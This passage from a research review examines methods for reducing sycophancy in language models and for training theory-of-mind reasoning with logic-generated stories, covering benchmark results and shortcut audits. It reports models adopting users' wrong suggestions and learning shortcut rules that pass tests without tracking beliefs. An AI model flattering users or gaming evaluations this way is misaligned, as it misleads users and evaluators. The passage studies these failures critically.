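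Using the model's own fresh answers mattered. When the researchers instead fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became slightly more sycophantic.

MMLU covers subjects outside the training collections, so these results show some transfer to new topics. They show little about transfer to new tasks, because training and testing both used multiple-choice questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer.

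### Other wordings, positions and cues

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran harder tests of this kind of training. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer variants, using the same 1,213 questions for each method. One variant matches attention patterns. The other, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the user's option about as often with the opinion as without it. During training, they always placed the opinion before the question.

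All four methods reduced sycophancy towards the kind of suggestion used in training. Rewording the suggestion made little difference as long as it stayed before the answer options. But when it came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the sycophancy in either model, and BCT made Llama more sycophantic than it was before training. Training BCT with suggestions in four positions made it work on those at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama this halved its effect on those at the beginning.

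Transfer to other kinds of misleading cue was also weaker. Gupta and colleagues tried five, including an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong answers. On Llama, BCT reduced the average rate at which these cues misled the model by only 0.0005. Rate matching transferred best, but much of its advantage on Gemma came from the trained model's tendency to answer "D". The model chose D on 54% of questions with no cue, which made it seem unaffected by cues suggesting A, B or C.

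The result that most complicates the case for BCT came from a control in which the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers to plain questions, with no opinions in the data. The control achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in sycophancy on the main test, though on Llama it made sycophancy worse. Researchers therefore need to run the same training without the paired prompts before crediting them with an improvement.

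Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well to start with. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tried it on models that were already sycophantic, and it made them more sycophantic.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to combine random opinions with rewards for correct answers. They added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to two-option questions, and made the claims correct exactly half the time. The model earned a reward for each correct answer, a bonus if the claim was wrong, and a penalty for following a wrong claim. It earned nothing extra for agreeing with a correct claim. They trained on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and held back biology, computer science, economics and health for testing. Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3%, and they report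 that the resistance carried over to expert claims and irrelevant information, which the training never used.

Part of that gain has nothing to do with cues, because the model's accuracy with no cue also rose, from 66.2% to 80.8%, on the validation questions, which came from the training subjects. A better measure of a cue's influence is the difference in accuracy between prompts where it points to the right answer and prompts where it points to the wrong one. After training, this difference rose from 8.0 to 9.6 points for crowd claims and from 9.0 to 15.4 for expert claims, but fell from 32.9 to 7.8 for irrelevant information. With only 246 validation questions, the small changes may be noise, and the model did keep its original answer somewhat more often when the crowd was wrong. Still, these figures give little sign that crowds or experts influenced the model less after training.

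### When the user is an expert

A model should sometimes let a user's opinion change its answer, which the standard used so far doesn't allow. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of deference, gives the example of a patient who changes her mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis. Nobody would call her sycophantic, because the doctor's opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (2025) makes the same point about tests that count every changed answer as a failure.

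A model should learn to weigh a user's opinion by how reliable the user is on the question. When the user has no special knowledge, a model that has learnt this will behave the same as one that has learnt only to ignore opinions, so a test needs an expert user to tell them apart. Suppose a pharmacist is right about 80% of questions of a certain kind, each with two possible answers, and she disagrees with the model. If the model was 60% sure of its answer, by Bayes' rule it should now be only 27% sure, and it should switch to hers. If it was 95% sure, it should still be 83% sure and keep its answer. A sycophantic model would switch in both cases, while a model that ignores opinions would keep its answer in both.

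The training methods above push models towards never changing an answer because of a user's opinion. Every user in Wei's template is a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, commenting on what the prompt calls a claim about linguistics, but the template is built so that the professor's opinion gives no information about whether the claim is true. Both consistency losses are lowest when the opinion has no effect, whoever holds it. Wang and colleagues aim for answers that don't depend on the cue. As Gupta and colleagues observe, the original tests of consistency training used only wrong suggestions, so they couldn't reveal the harm of ignoring correct ones.

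Gupta and colleagues also tested correct suggestions, on questions that the models got wrong by themselves. All four methods reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. A version of BCT that used the true labels to keep the user's answer when it was right did not make the model selective either. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a defect, but their users offered no credentials or reasons, and a model that gives such suggestions no weight will ignore the correct ones along with the wrong ones. Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, since a well-supported claim can be false and a lucky guess can be true. On that view, the experiment shows that models miss some correct answers by ignoring users, but not that ignoring them was unreasonable.

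Training a model to resist users' baseless objections can make it worse at accepting valid corrections. For *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving reasons. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to baseless objections 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown a reference note with the evidence. The same model used notes better, however, after training on questions about obscure people and works. Training on both skills, resisting baseless objections and using evidence, improved both on three of four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B but on only one of four for Qwen3 8B.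 *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) also found that training only to resist made models bad at accepting correct arguments, and that training models to do both worked best.

Current frontier models give some weight to a source's reliability. Shapira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models a wrong answer and varied who endorsed it. The models followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed users, and they followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. Telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference, which suggests that they weren't deferring mainly to win the user's approval. But the models that resisted users best also resisted good sources. When half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and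 27% of credible sources' suggestions, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) came closest to training the missing skill directly. It used two-answer problems in which artificial clues determine how sure the model should be, then added a source that contradicts the model and states its own accuracy. The model should switch answers only if the source's reliability is greater than the model's confidence, as in the pharmacist's case. The training problems paired the same reliability with different levels of confidence, so a model could not succeed by memorising which sources to trust.

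Preference training on these problems raised Qwen2.5 7B's share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%, and the model required a more reliable source when it had been more confident in its own answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate the same correct answers reached only 50%. This may also be a problem for other methods that rely on imitation, such as Wei's and BCT, although the evidence comes from one narrow task. The preference-trained model had seen only decimals in training, but it was correct on 81% of problems that used percentages and 43% of those with phrasings like "3 of 4 comparable cases".

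Yang and Yeung also separated expertise from prestige. When a "senior expert" with an audited accuracy of only 50% disagreed with it, the trained model kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 44% before training. It did less well in the opposite case, too often refusing to follow an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%.

In these problems, the source's own message contained the reliability figure. When the researchers supplied an independent audit and had the source claim a different figure, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. A real user who says she is a pharmacist is also vouching for herself, so a user who exaggerates her expertise could talk a model trained this way out of a correct answer.

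## Training examples made from formal theories of knowledge

Yang and Yeung could mark each of their model's decisions as right or wrong because they built their problems around a rule that settles when to switch answers. Formal theories of knowledge let developers do the same for stories about who believes what. A program describes a situation in logic, works out what each character believes, and writes the situation up in English with a question. The answers follow by proof, so they don't have to come from a human rater or another language model. Developers can generate as many problems as they like, make them harder by adding characters, and control how often the belief in question is false.

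### Possible worlds and Sally's marble

Much of this research uses dynamic epistemic logic, which describes what agents believe and how events change it. Its basic device is the possible world, a complete way things might be. An agent believes a claim if it is true in every world she has not ruled out. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, define an epistemic model as a triple (W, R, V):

- W is a set of possible worlds.
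- R gives each agent a relation between worlds. "w Rₐ v" means that if w is the actual world, agent a has not ruled out v.
- V lists the worlds in which each basic claim is true.

Agent a believes φ at world w exactly when φ is true at every world v such that w Rₐ v. Since φ can itself be a claim about belief, the definition also covers beliefs about beliefs, to any depth.

An event model describes what might be happening at one moment. It contains one or more events, each with a precondition (what must be true for it to happen) and a postcondition (what it makes true). A second relation, Q, specifies which events each agent has not ruled out while a given event takes place.

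The product update combines the epistemic model and the event model into a new epistemic model. Its worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which event e could happen in world w. At (w, e), an agent considers (v, f) possible if she considered v possible at w and considers f possible when e happens. The postcondition of e determines which facts change, and all other facts stay as they were in w.

Psychologists have long tested children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. The logic handles the move as follows:

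1. Before the move, one world, w, is enough. In w the marble is in the basket, and w is the only world that either Sally or Anne has not ruled out, so both believe the marble is in the basket.
2. The event model has two events. In m, Anne moves the marble to the box. In n, nothing happens. The actual event is m. Anne knows what she is doing, so she rules out n. Sally is outside and assumes that nothing has happened, so she rules out m.
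3. The update produces two worlds, (w, m) and (w, n).

| World | Where the marble is | What Sally has not ruled out | What Anne has not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, m), the actual world | Box | (w, n) | (w, m) |
| (w, n) | Basket | (w, n) | (w, n) |

In the actual world, the marble is in the box, but Sally believes it is in the basket. The table also shows what each person believes about the other's beliefs. Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, because that is true at (w, m), the only world Anne considers possible. Sally wrongly believes that Anne also believes the marble is in the basket.

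Logicians model knowledge in the same way but require that nobody rules out the actual world. Any claim that is true in every world an agent has not ruled out is then true in the actual world, so "know" is factive, meaning that only true claims can be known. Sally has ruled out the actual world, so her relation can represent belief but not knowledge.

The proof depends on the assumption in step 2 that Sally believes nothing has happened. If she were suspicious, she would rule out neither m nor n, so she would have no belief about which container the marble is in. A programmer has to choose such assumptions before the logic can be used to work out their consequences.

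### Turning the logic into text and labels

*MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) was an early attempt to make language problems from this logic. It used public announcements, the simplest kind of event. Everyone hears a public announcement and rules out every world where it is false. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. Alice still can't tell whether she is muddy, because the mud she sees on Bob is enough to make the announcement true. Then Bob says that he doesn't know whether he is muddy. If Alice were clean, Bob would have seen that and known he was muddy, so Alice now knows that she is muddy.

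For each problem, their program chose two to four people, a fact about each of them (such as having a muddy forehead or being thirsty), which facts each person could observe, and a list of announcements. It then wrote a premise in English and a hypothesis such as "Alice can know whether Bob is muddy". A model checker, a program that evaluates logical formulas, determined whether the hypothesis followed from the premise.

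Sileo and Lernould trained a small language model, DeBERTa-small, on 11,200 of these problems, and it solved 83% of the validation problems. The same program generated both sets, so the score is in-distribution. They trained the model mainly to find problems with shortcuts, assuming that any problem such a small model answered with high confidence probably contained a giveaway. They did not test whether the training helped on other tasks. Language models of the time did badly without this training. Larger versions of GPT-3 showed no clear improvement over smaller ones, and GPT-4 solved 14 of 20 problems.

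Wu and colleagues also used the logic to produce labels, but for each step of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. They generated 20,000 problems with the program behind Hi-ToM, a benchmark of stories in which people enter rooms, move objects, leave and talk. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a trace for each problem, stating after every sentence of the story what the character in question believed. A simulator also computed the character's beliefs, by product update, and marked each step correct or incorrect.

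With these labels they trained a verifier, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that gives each step a score f between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the training penalty for a step is

−[y log f + (1 − y) log(1 − f)],

which is lowest when the score matches the label. The model that answers the questions gets no training at all. It writes up to 1,024 traces for a story, the verifier scores them, and the answer whose traces have the highest total score wins. If three traces ending in "basket" score 0.2 each and one ending in "box" scores 0.9, the method picks "box", although a majority vote would pick "basket".

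On Hi-ToM stories, using the verifier to choose answers raised Llama 3.2 3B from 47.4% to 81.0% and Qwen3 4B from 75.1% to 84.5%. Majority voting without the verifier did not help. But the verifier was trained on stories from the same generator, so a fairer test is the set of handwritten stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski published in 2023. Besides false-belief stories, the set includes three kinds of control story, in which the character sees the object being moved, the character hears about the move, or the object is not moved. The table gives accuracy in percent for one answer without the verifier and for the answer chosen with it.

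| Model | False beliefs: without | with | All four kinds: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.3 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.2 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.2 | 35.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 27.5 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the verifier judges whether reasoning is justified rather than merely fitting patterns in its training data. The controls give this some support, because a verifier that always favoured the object's old location would have lowered the scores on stories where the character sees the move. But the gains for the two larger models are small. Every score with the verifier is a multiple of 2.5 points on each kind of story, which suggests there were about 40 stories of each kind. A gain of four or five points is then only six to eight stories out of 160. The 1.7B model gains far more, but it started well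 below the score expected from choosing between two locations at random. It may often have failed to produce a usable answer, and the verifier may have helped partly by picking traces that contained one.

### Stories that require tracking beliefs

Randomly generated stories are mostly useless for teaching a model to track beliefs. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) generated 1,000 random stories about people who come and go and move objects. In at least 78% of them, every question about belief had the same answer whichever character it named. A model trained on such stories could do very well by tracking where the objects are and ignoring the characters' beliefs.

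The ExploreToM system searches for better stories, each a sequence of actions such as entering a room, moving an object, salting an apple, or telling someone something in private. Each action is a function that changes the state of the world and of everyone's beliefs, and the programmers wrote these changes by hand. The system can also add a secret observer, or a witness who is distracted by a phone. It then generates questions and answers from the tracked states, without using a language model.

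To find hard stories, ExploreToM builds them a few actions at a time and extends the most promising ones first, using a search method called A*. It ranks a partial story s by

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where a lower value is better. The first term, g(s), is the share of questions about s that a chosen language model answers correctly. The second, h(s), is 0.1 times the share of random continuations that fail to meet the user's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. A story on which the model gets 40% right, and which half of the continuations would complete properly, therefore scores 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. The search found stories on which GPT-4o got as few as 9% of questions right. It beat the simpler method of generating many stories and keeping the hardest by only two points of accuracy, though its stories were also shorter.

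The raw stories are stilted, so a language model rewrites them as natural prose, one action at a time. Another check tries to confirm that the rewriting has not changed the characters' beliefs. A person's answers to 100 questions about raw stories agreed with the program's 99% of the time. On 100 questions about rewritten stories, agreement fell to 89%. The sample is small, but it suggests that rewriting the stories removes some of the reliability that made formal labels attractive.

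Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 combinations of story, question and answer. The training set included both raw and rewritten stories, but none with secret observers or distracted witnesses. They then tested the model on five existing benchmarks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for OpenToM, which uses F1 scores from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | How its stories were made | Before | After |
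|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | By a program, from a few actions | 68 | 95 |
| Hi-ToM | By a program, from a few actions | 30 | 59 |
| BigToM | With a language model | 75 | 81 |
| OpenToM | With a language model | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | With a language model | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The model improved most on ToMi, whose stories are closest to its training data. ToMi's characters can only enter, leave and move objects between containers, and ExploreToM's stories include all three actions. The gains on BigToM and OpenToM were much smaller. The model did not improve on FANToM, but this gives little evidence about whether the training generalises, because the untrained model got almost nothing right. FANToM's texts can exceed 1,000 tokens, while the training examples had at most 300, and the researchers suspect that this difference explains the lack of improvement.

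Some of the improvement could also come from better tracking of objects rather than better reasoning about belief. Models without this training did worse on questions with the same answer for every character. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of questions whose answer depended on the character. But when the researchers trained five versions of the model with different proportions of stories that required tracking separate beliefs, a high proportion was crucial for doing well on ToMi, so practice with objects alone was not enough.

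The training did little harm to performance on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 69% to 67% on the MMLU exam and stayed at 96% on tracking the state of a dialogue. Researchers have since also used ExploreToM's stories for reinforcement learning, where shortcuts became a problem.

### Teaching a method of justification

Dynamic epistemic logic records what agents believe but not their reasons, so it omits the justification in the traditional analysis of knowledge. *Pramana* (Sathish, 2026) starts from Navya-Nyaya, or "new logic", an Indian school whose theory centres on the source of a claim. The school grew out of the much older Nyaya tradition and took systematic form in Gangesa's treatise of about 1325. Sathish adapted its method into six phases and trained models to write them out.

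One training example is a puzzle in which Alice, Bob and Carol each own one of three pets: a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice does not have the cat, Bob has the dog, and Carol does not have the fish. The solution goes through these phases:

1. *Samshaya* (doubt) identifies what is uncertain. Here, several ways of assigning the pets seem possible.
2. *Pramana* (sources of knowledge) sorts the evidence. "Bob has the dog" counts as perception, because the puzzle states it. "Neither Alice nor Carol has the dog" is an inference. Two more sources are comparison with similar puzzles and testimony, which here means accepted principles of logic.
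3. *Pancha avayava* (the five-part argument) gives a thesis, a reason, a general rule with an example, an application of the rule to the case, and a conclusion. The first argument uses all five to establish that Bob has the dog.
4. *Tarka* (counterfactual testing) assumes the opposite of the conclusion. If Carol did not have the cat, she would have no pet, since Bob has the dog and she cannot have the fish.
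5. *Hetvabhasa* (fallacy detection) checks for five kinds of bad reasoning, such as circular argument.
6. *Nirnaya* (ascertainment) gives the answer and marks it either as definitive knowledge or as a hypothesis that still needs verification. Alice has the fish, Bob the dog and Carol the cat.

Sathish wrote 55 examples and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 44 of them, keeping the other 11 for validation. The training took 17 minutes and cost less than a dollar. He reports that, on a test of ten puzzles, the model gave the correct answer every time but followed the required format only four times. He concludes that the model learnt the content of the method before its form.

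Ten puzzles are too few to support that conclusion, even if the scores were beyond doubt. A model that is right 75% of the time would solve all ten about once in 18 attempts. The 100% score is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The breakdown by type of puzzle adds up to only four correct answers out of ten. The confidence interval reported for the 100% score is 51% to 100%, which is what the paper's usual formula gives for four correct answers out of four. For ten out of ten, the lower end would be 72%. Perhaps both calculations counted only the four outputs in the proper format. The paper prints one correct answer in a faulty format, so the true score may be higher than four.

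The test puzzles are not clearly new either. Two have labels from the training collection, though they may have been among the 11 examples kept for validation. Another is the pet puzzle above with "cat" and "dog" swapped.

The trained model has also not been compared fairly with the original. Both scored 40% in the only direct comparison, but Sathish cut off their answers after 256 tokens, while complete answers averaged more than 3,000. The original model had already learnt to reason at length, and it might have solved all ten puzzles if allowed to finish.

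The printed outputs suggest that the model may have learnt some of the method's form without its content. For the altered pet puzzle, it classifies the doubt as *vipratipatti*, which the paper defines as contradictory testimony, although no statements in the puzzle contradict each other. Sathish puts a nearly identical puzzle in a different category when explaining the method. The model then checks for fallacies by writing "No" after the names of five fallacies, without giving reasons. The paper nevertheless presents this output as a perfect example of the method.

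None of the training or test puzzles is about what anyone believes. They all have definite solutions, so they don't test whether the model can recognise when it has only a hypothesis. Recognising this is the part of the method most relevant to separating knowledge from belief.

### From the formalism to ordinary talk

These projects all assume that a model which learns to solve formal problems will reason better about belief in ordinary language. But logic and ordinary usage differ on one of KaBLE's nested questions. If James knows that Mary knows that p, the logic implies that James knows p, but KaBLE also accepts the answer "undeterminable". Agents in the logic also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which no person does. Sileo and Lernould allowed for this by writing that a character "can know" something, meaning that she could work it out even if she fails to.

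The generators also include conventions that have little to do with belief. In the instructions Wu and colleagues give for Hi-ToM stories, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. That is sensible if the speaker saw more, but people also consider whether a speaker is lying or has forgotten. A model trained on thousands of these stories may learn the convention along with the reasoning, and scoring its answers with the same generator would reward it for both.

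Programs can do the formal part of the task without any training. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate each sentence of a story into simple facts and judge what each character could observe, while fixed rules carry out most of the updating. To answer what Alice thinks Bob thinks, the system constructs the story as Alice sees it and then, within that version, the story as Bob sees it. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, it answered every Hi-ToM question correctly, up to the fourth order of belief. But the researchers supply rules for each benchmark about who can observe what, such as the Hi-ToM rule that everyone notices when a character enters or leaves a room. In ordinary conversation, a model has no such rules and must work out what each person is likely to have noticed.

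The results from ExploreToM and DEL-ToM suggest that training on formal problems carries over to some stories that were made differently, though the gains shrink as the stories become less like the training data. Mixing sources of training data may help. *XToM* (2025), which presents a multilingual set of belief tests, reports that fine-tuning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on both simple stories and negotiation dialogues gave more robust results across languages than using one source.

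None of these projects tested its trained model on a question like "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The training may not help much with such questions. They are trivial in the logic, because the premise already contains the answer. Models that fail them seem mostly to answer whether p is true instead. Formal training problems give models little practice in noticing the difference between whether p is true and whether someone believes it, because the claim or belief in question is always specified exactly.

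## Reinforcement learning on stories about false beliefs

Generated stories come with stored answers, so developers can also use them for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Since 2025, several teams have trained small models this way on stories about false beliefs to test whether the models learn to track beliefs in general or only to answer one kind of question.

### The reward and an early success

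*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical two-part reward. The model gains 1 point if it puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections, and loses 1 if it doesn't. It also gains 2 points if its answer matches the stored one, and loses 2 if it doesn't.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the rewards of responses to the same question. If the model writes 16 responses in the proper format and 4 are right, the average reward is (4 × 3 − 12 × 1) / 16 = 0, so each right response is 3 points above the average and each wrong one is 1 point below. The size of the update depends on these differences, so if all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

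A lucky guess earns the same 3 points as an answer reached by working out what each character saw. Researchers still hoped that models would learn to reason well, because this seemed to have happened with logic puzzles. According to Lu and colleagues, a project called Logic-RL trained a 7-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles with similar rewards. The model learned to reflect on its answers and check them, and it also improved on competition mathematics.

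Lu and colleagues trained five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 3,200 questions. They made 2,000 of these with the program that generates Hi-ToM and took the rest from ExploreToM. Hi-ToM's questions range from order zero, which asks where an object really is, to the fourth order, as in "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" The researchers left fourth-order questions out of training and used 600 of them as a test. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly. For comparison, GPT-4o scored 46.2%.

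| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

The gains extended to ToMi, which was not in the training data. There, reinforcement learning raised the ordinary 7B model from 55% to 74%.

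These scores probably do not reflect skill at reasoning about other minds. The smallest model beat GPT-4o by nearly 40 points on questions that Lu and colleagues consider difficult even for people. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to give only the answer with no reasoning, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The smaller models also wrote much less after reinforcement learning. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its accuracy on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and conclude that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating anyone's beliefs.

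The long-context 7B model did keep reasoning at length. Giving its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini raised that model's accuracy on fourth-order questions from 30.5% to 91.8%, or to 77.3% when the researchers removed the concluding sentence. This suggests that the reasoning had useful content, although the earlier sentences may also have given away the answer.

Reinforcement learning neither helped nor harmed the models' performance on school mathematics, so training on these stories did not produce the transfer to mathematics reported for logic puzzles. Supervised fine-tuning brought mathematics scores close to zero.

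### Seven training mixtures

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested the generalisation more severely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three datasets, with 900 examples from each. The reward was 0.1 for the proper format and a further 1 for a correct answer. The datasets differ considerably:

- Hi-ToM's stories come from templates, and each question has 15 possible answers. The researchers again left fourth-order questions out of the training.
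- FANToM consists of natural-sounding conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others discuss. The training questions had two possible answers.
- From ExploreToM, the researchers used only the stories rewritten as ordinary prose, and they chose 70% of the questions to require reasoning about belief.

The training data left out OpenToM, which served as the main test. OpenToM is a collection of longer stories that a language model wrote about characters and the objects they move. The training data also left out some FANToM questions that ask for a list, such as everyone in the conversation who knows a certain fact. The table gives accuracy in percent. The untrained model also reasoned in writing before it answered.

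| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7 | 93.0 | 59.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2 | 24.0 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
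| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Every model improved greatly on the datasets it trained on, but none clearly improved on OpenToM. The OpenToM sample had about 600 questions, so chance alone could move a score by around four points either way. The test could have missed a small gain, but not one as large as the gains on the training datasets. When training continued for ten passes through the data, scores on the training datasets kept rising while scores on the other datasets stayed flat.

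After training on Hi-ToM, the model answered 94.2% of fourth-order questions correctly, but its score on OpenToM's second-order questions about where an object is fell from 44% to 42%. After training on FANToM, it got over 90% of the two-option questions right but did slightly worse than before when asked to list who knew something, even though the conversations were of the same kind.

The FANToM gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the untrained model's 27% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If the model was consistently choosing the wrong option, it could have reached 73% by reversing its answers.

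### When the hardest questions become the easiest

Sarangi and Salam then trained the same model on different orders of Hi-ToM question, with 900 examples each time. The table gives its accuracy on each order in percent.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
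| Second order | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Third order | 43.3 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Fourth order | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First and second | 75.8 | 75.8 | 68.9 | 62.5 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| All four | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.8 | 94.2 |

The untrained model was generally less accurate on higher-order questions, as people are. Training on the first three orders reversed this pattern, and the model did best on the fourth order, which was not in its training. Training on the fourth order alone almost halved its accuracy on first-order questions.

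Anyone who can work out what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks must also be able to work out what Avery thinks, so a model that can answer the first question but not the second probably isn't working out what the characters think.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, noticed the same reversal in a model they had trained on Hi-ToM and checked the dataset by hand. They found that a simple rule correctly answers 95% of all the questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The rule is to name the place where the object was when the outermost person in the question left. In the tangerine question, that person is Oliver.

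A simplified story shows how a rule about departures could work best on the deepest questions, which their one-line statement of the rule doesn't explain. Suppose five people enter a room together and leave one at a time, and some of them move a tangerine before they go. People who have left miss any later moves and assume nothing has changed, while those still in the room see who leaves and when. The answer to "Where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the tangerine is?" is then wherever it was when the first of those four people left.

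A model could approximate this by always answering with the place where the tangerine was when the first person left. That answer is correct whenever the question names the first person to leave. A first-order question names one of the five people, a second-order question names two, and so on, so if the names are random, the chances of this are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for orders one to four. The approximation would score somewhat higher than these percentages because the tangerine sometimes stays put. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35%, 53%, 73% and 86%.

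This resemblance shows that a model could produce the reversed pattern by following such a rule, without representing any beliefs. It doesn't prove that the model did so, because real Hi-ToM stories are more complicated. Characters come back for further rounds, and some talk to each other. Such a rule might also explain why the training didn't help with OpenToM. In one OpenToM story that Zhong and colleagues discuss, Joseph leaves a bedroom and returns in time to see Sergio move a banana. A rule about where the banana was when Joseph left gives the wrong answer about where he now thinks it is.

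### Checking the datasets for shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues went on to audit eight datasets, using two checks. For one, they show a language model a small, varied sample of questions with their answers and ask it to propose shortcut rules. They turn each rule into a short program and measure its accuracy A on other questions from the dataset. The baseline A₀ is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the commonest answer, whichever is higher. A rule counts as a shortcut if

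A − A₀ ≥ 0.2

and the difference is statistically significant.

The other check tests whether the wording gives away the correct option, for example because that option is longer or shares more words with the story. It scores each such feature from 0 to 1 by how much information it carries about which option is correct, and flags the dataset if the average score is 0.15 or more. A dataset that fails either check is classed as "shortcut-prone".

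Hi-ToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM failed. OpenToM passed, as did ToMATO, a set of conversations, and two datasets that include video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. These are some of the rules that worked on the datasets that failed:

- In FANToM, answering "yes" to "Does this person know ...?" whenever the person's name appears in the relevant part of the conversation is right 85% of the time. When one of two options states that the text does not provide the information, the other option is always right.
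- In ExploreToM, the answer to a question about which room something is in is nearly always the only room, or the most prominent room, in the story. For questions about containers, the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. With one further rule, for questions about where an object was at the beginning, this approach gets 91% of the dataset right.
- In ToMi, the answer to a question containing "really" or "now" is always the object's final container.

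"Shortcut" is an odd name for the ToMi rule, because "Where is the apple really?" is a question about the apple's final location, which is what the rule gives. Naming the only room in a story is also a correct way to answer the question. These questions give a model no practice in reasoning about belief, but they don't teach it a false method either. The FANToM rules do, because they produce answers about what people know regardless of what those people heard. Zhong and colleagues treat both problems alike, although developers would fix the first by removing questions and the second by rewriting them.

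A dataset can pass the audit even if its best rule beats the baseline by 15 points. The auditing model may also miss rules that training would find, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts may remain undiscovered.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, using reinforcement learning with written reasoning, to see how a flagged dataset affects a model. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, while its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without written reasoning had almost the same effect, and so did all three methods on a 3B model. Language models rated the logical consistency of the written reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards.

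This seems to conflict with Sclar and colleagues' original ExploreToM experiment, in which fine-tuning nearly doubled Llama 3.1 8B's Hi-ToM score. ExploreToM data can therefore help with Hi-ToM under some conditions, even if it contains shortcuts. Sclar and colleagues started from a different model and used almost 80,000 training examples, while Sarangi and Salam, who also saw Hi-ToM scores fall, used 900. Either difference might matter, but nobody seems to have tested them separately.

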